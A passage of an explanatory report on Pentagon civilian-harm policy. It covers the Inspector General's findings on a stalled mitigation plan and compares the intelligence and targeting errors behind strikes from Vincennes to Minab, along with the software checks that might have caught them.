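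On 13 May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported on the plan behind these teams. The plan had 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, but it finished none of the 11 on time.

Some of the delay came from slow hiring and poor management. The steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. In February 2025, the acting undersecretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed to close or sharply reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports commands with analysis and training. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had stopped. The Army ended funding for a database of civilian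 harm that was due to start in October 2025 and for instructors who taught staff to challenge target identifications. By March 2025, one command had given up most of its staff for this work.

The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the undersecretary for policy did not accept that he needed one, so the recommendation remains unresolved. Just Security wrote that the report shows the Pentagon breaking its policy and the law. It also noted concerns about the political independence of the inspector general's office, whose previous head the Trump administration had dismissed. The Intercept (2026) reported that a former head of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" that understated the damage.

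The inspector general's report on the plan shows that the Pentagon had identified several of the weaknesses in these cases and then stopped work on them. One action, for example, required the Joint Staff to standardise the words intelligence and operations staff use for degrees of certainty. In Uruzgan, such a distinction was lost between the screeners and the captain, which helped turn reports of possible children into reports of adolescents. The inspector general judged that the Joint Staff's work on this action might not meet the plan's intent. The inspector general was evaluating the plan and did not set out to explain Minab, so the report can't show that a fuller team would have saved the school.

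### Where each error arose

| Attack | The error | Where it arose | Who or what had the contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing airliner taken for a descending fighter | The crew's reading of their screens | The ship's own computer |
| Belgrade, 1999 | An embassy taken for an arms agency | The target file | People who knew the embassy's new address |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Families taken for fighters | The drone crew's and captain's reading | The screeners in Florida |
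| Kunduz, 2015 | A hospital taken for a captured government building | The crew's search for the target | Headquarters, which had the no-strike list |
| Minab, 2026 | A school taken for part of a naval base | The target file | An analyst's note in a separate tool |

Remedies for automation bias, such as training and more review time, would mostly help where people misread the information they had. With another ten minutes, the captain in Uruzgan could have asked how many children the screeners had seen. Someone reviewing the Belgrade target could have spent a day on the file and found nothing wrong, unless he asked how the CIA had obtained the coordinates.

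The Minab strike only partly resembles the Belgrade one. The site's label was wrong long before the war, but any reviewer could have asked for a recent photograph, which would have shown a playground. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders also knew that some records were too old to trust. In that case, they accepted a risk that a short delay could have reduced, though they may not have misread anything. The pace of the first day made a delay harder to justify to the leaders who had ordered that pace.

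These cases don't show how often human approval fails. They became known because many people died, whereas a strike that an officer refused to approve seldom leaves a public record.

### What software could have changed

A simple program that compared target coordinates with the no-strike list might have saved the hospital in Kunduz, since the crew had sent the coordinates to headquarters. The Maven Smart System now shows protected places on the same map as targets. With that display, the staff at Bagram would have been much more likely to notice that the target was a hospital. On the Vincennes, a clear sign on the large screens that the aircraft was climbing might have corrected the men who were calling out that it was descending. Fogarty recommended a change of this kind.

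In Belgrade the same comparison would have found nothing, because the list was wrong. Only a source outside the military databases, such as a current city map, could have helped. Some targeting experts now want software to compare each target with public sites such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon announced a similar project in June 2026. The school in Minab operated openly, so such a check would have had a good chance of catching that error. Connecting the analyst's tool to the main database would have been even simpler.

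Software would have been less useful in Uruzgan. A recognition model might have counted the passengers more accurately, but telling a child from a small adult in drone video before dawn is hard for a machine too. If it had labelled all of them "adult male", the crew would have had one more reason to dismiss the screeners. The screeners had already reported children in chat messages, and a display that showed those messages directly to the captain might have helped more than another label.

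Warnings about old data are easy to dismiss when there are too many of them. According to CNN, much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old. A program that flagged all of it would have flagged a large share of the target list, and commanders under pressure to attack could have dismissed the warnings all at once. A warning that blocked a target until someone added a recent image would be harder to ignore, but it would slow the opening attack, and commanders would want a way to bypass it.

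Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Before February, some staff wrongly expected Maven to make such a check. They now have a better reason to rely on it, and they will need to know which errors it misses.
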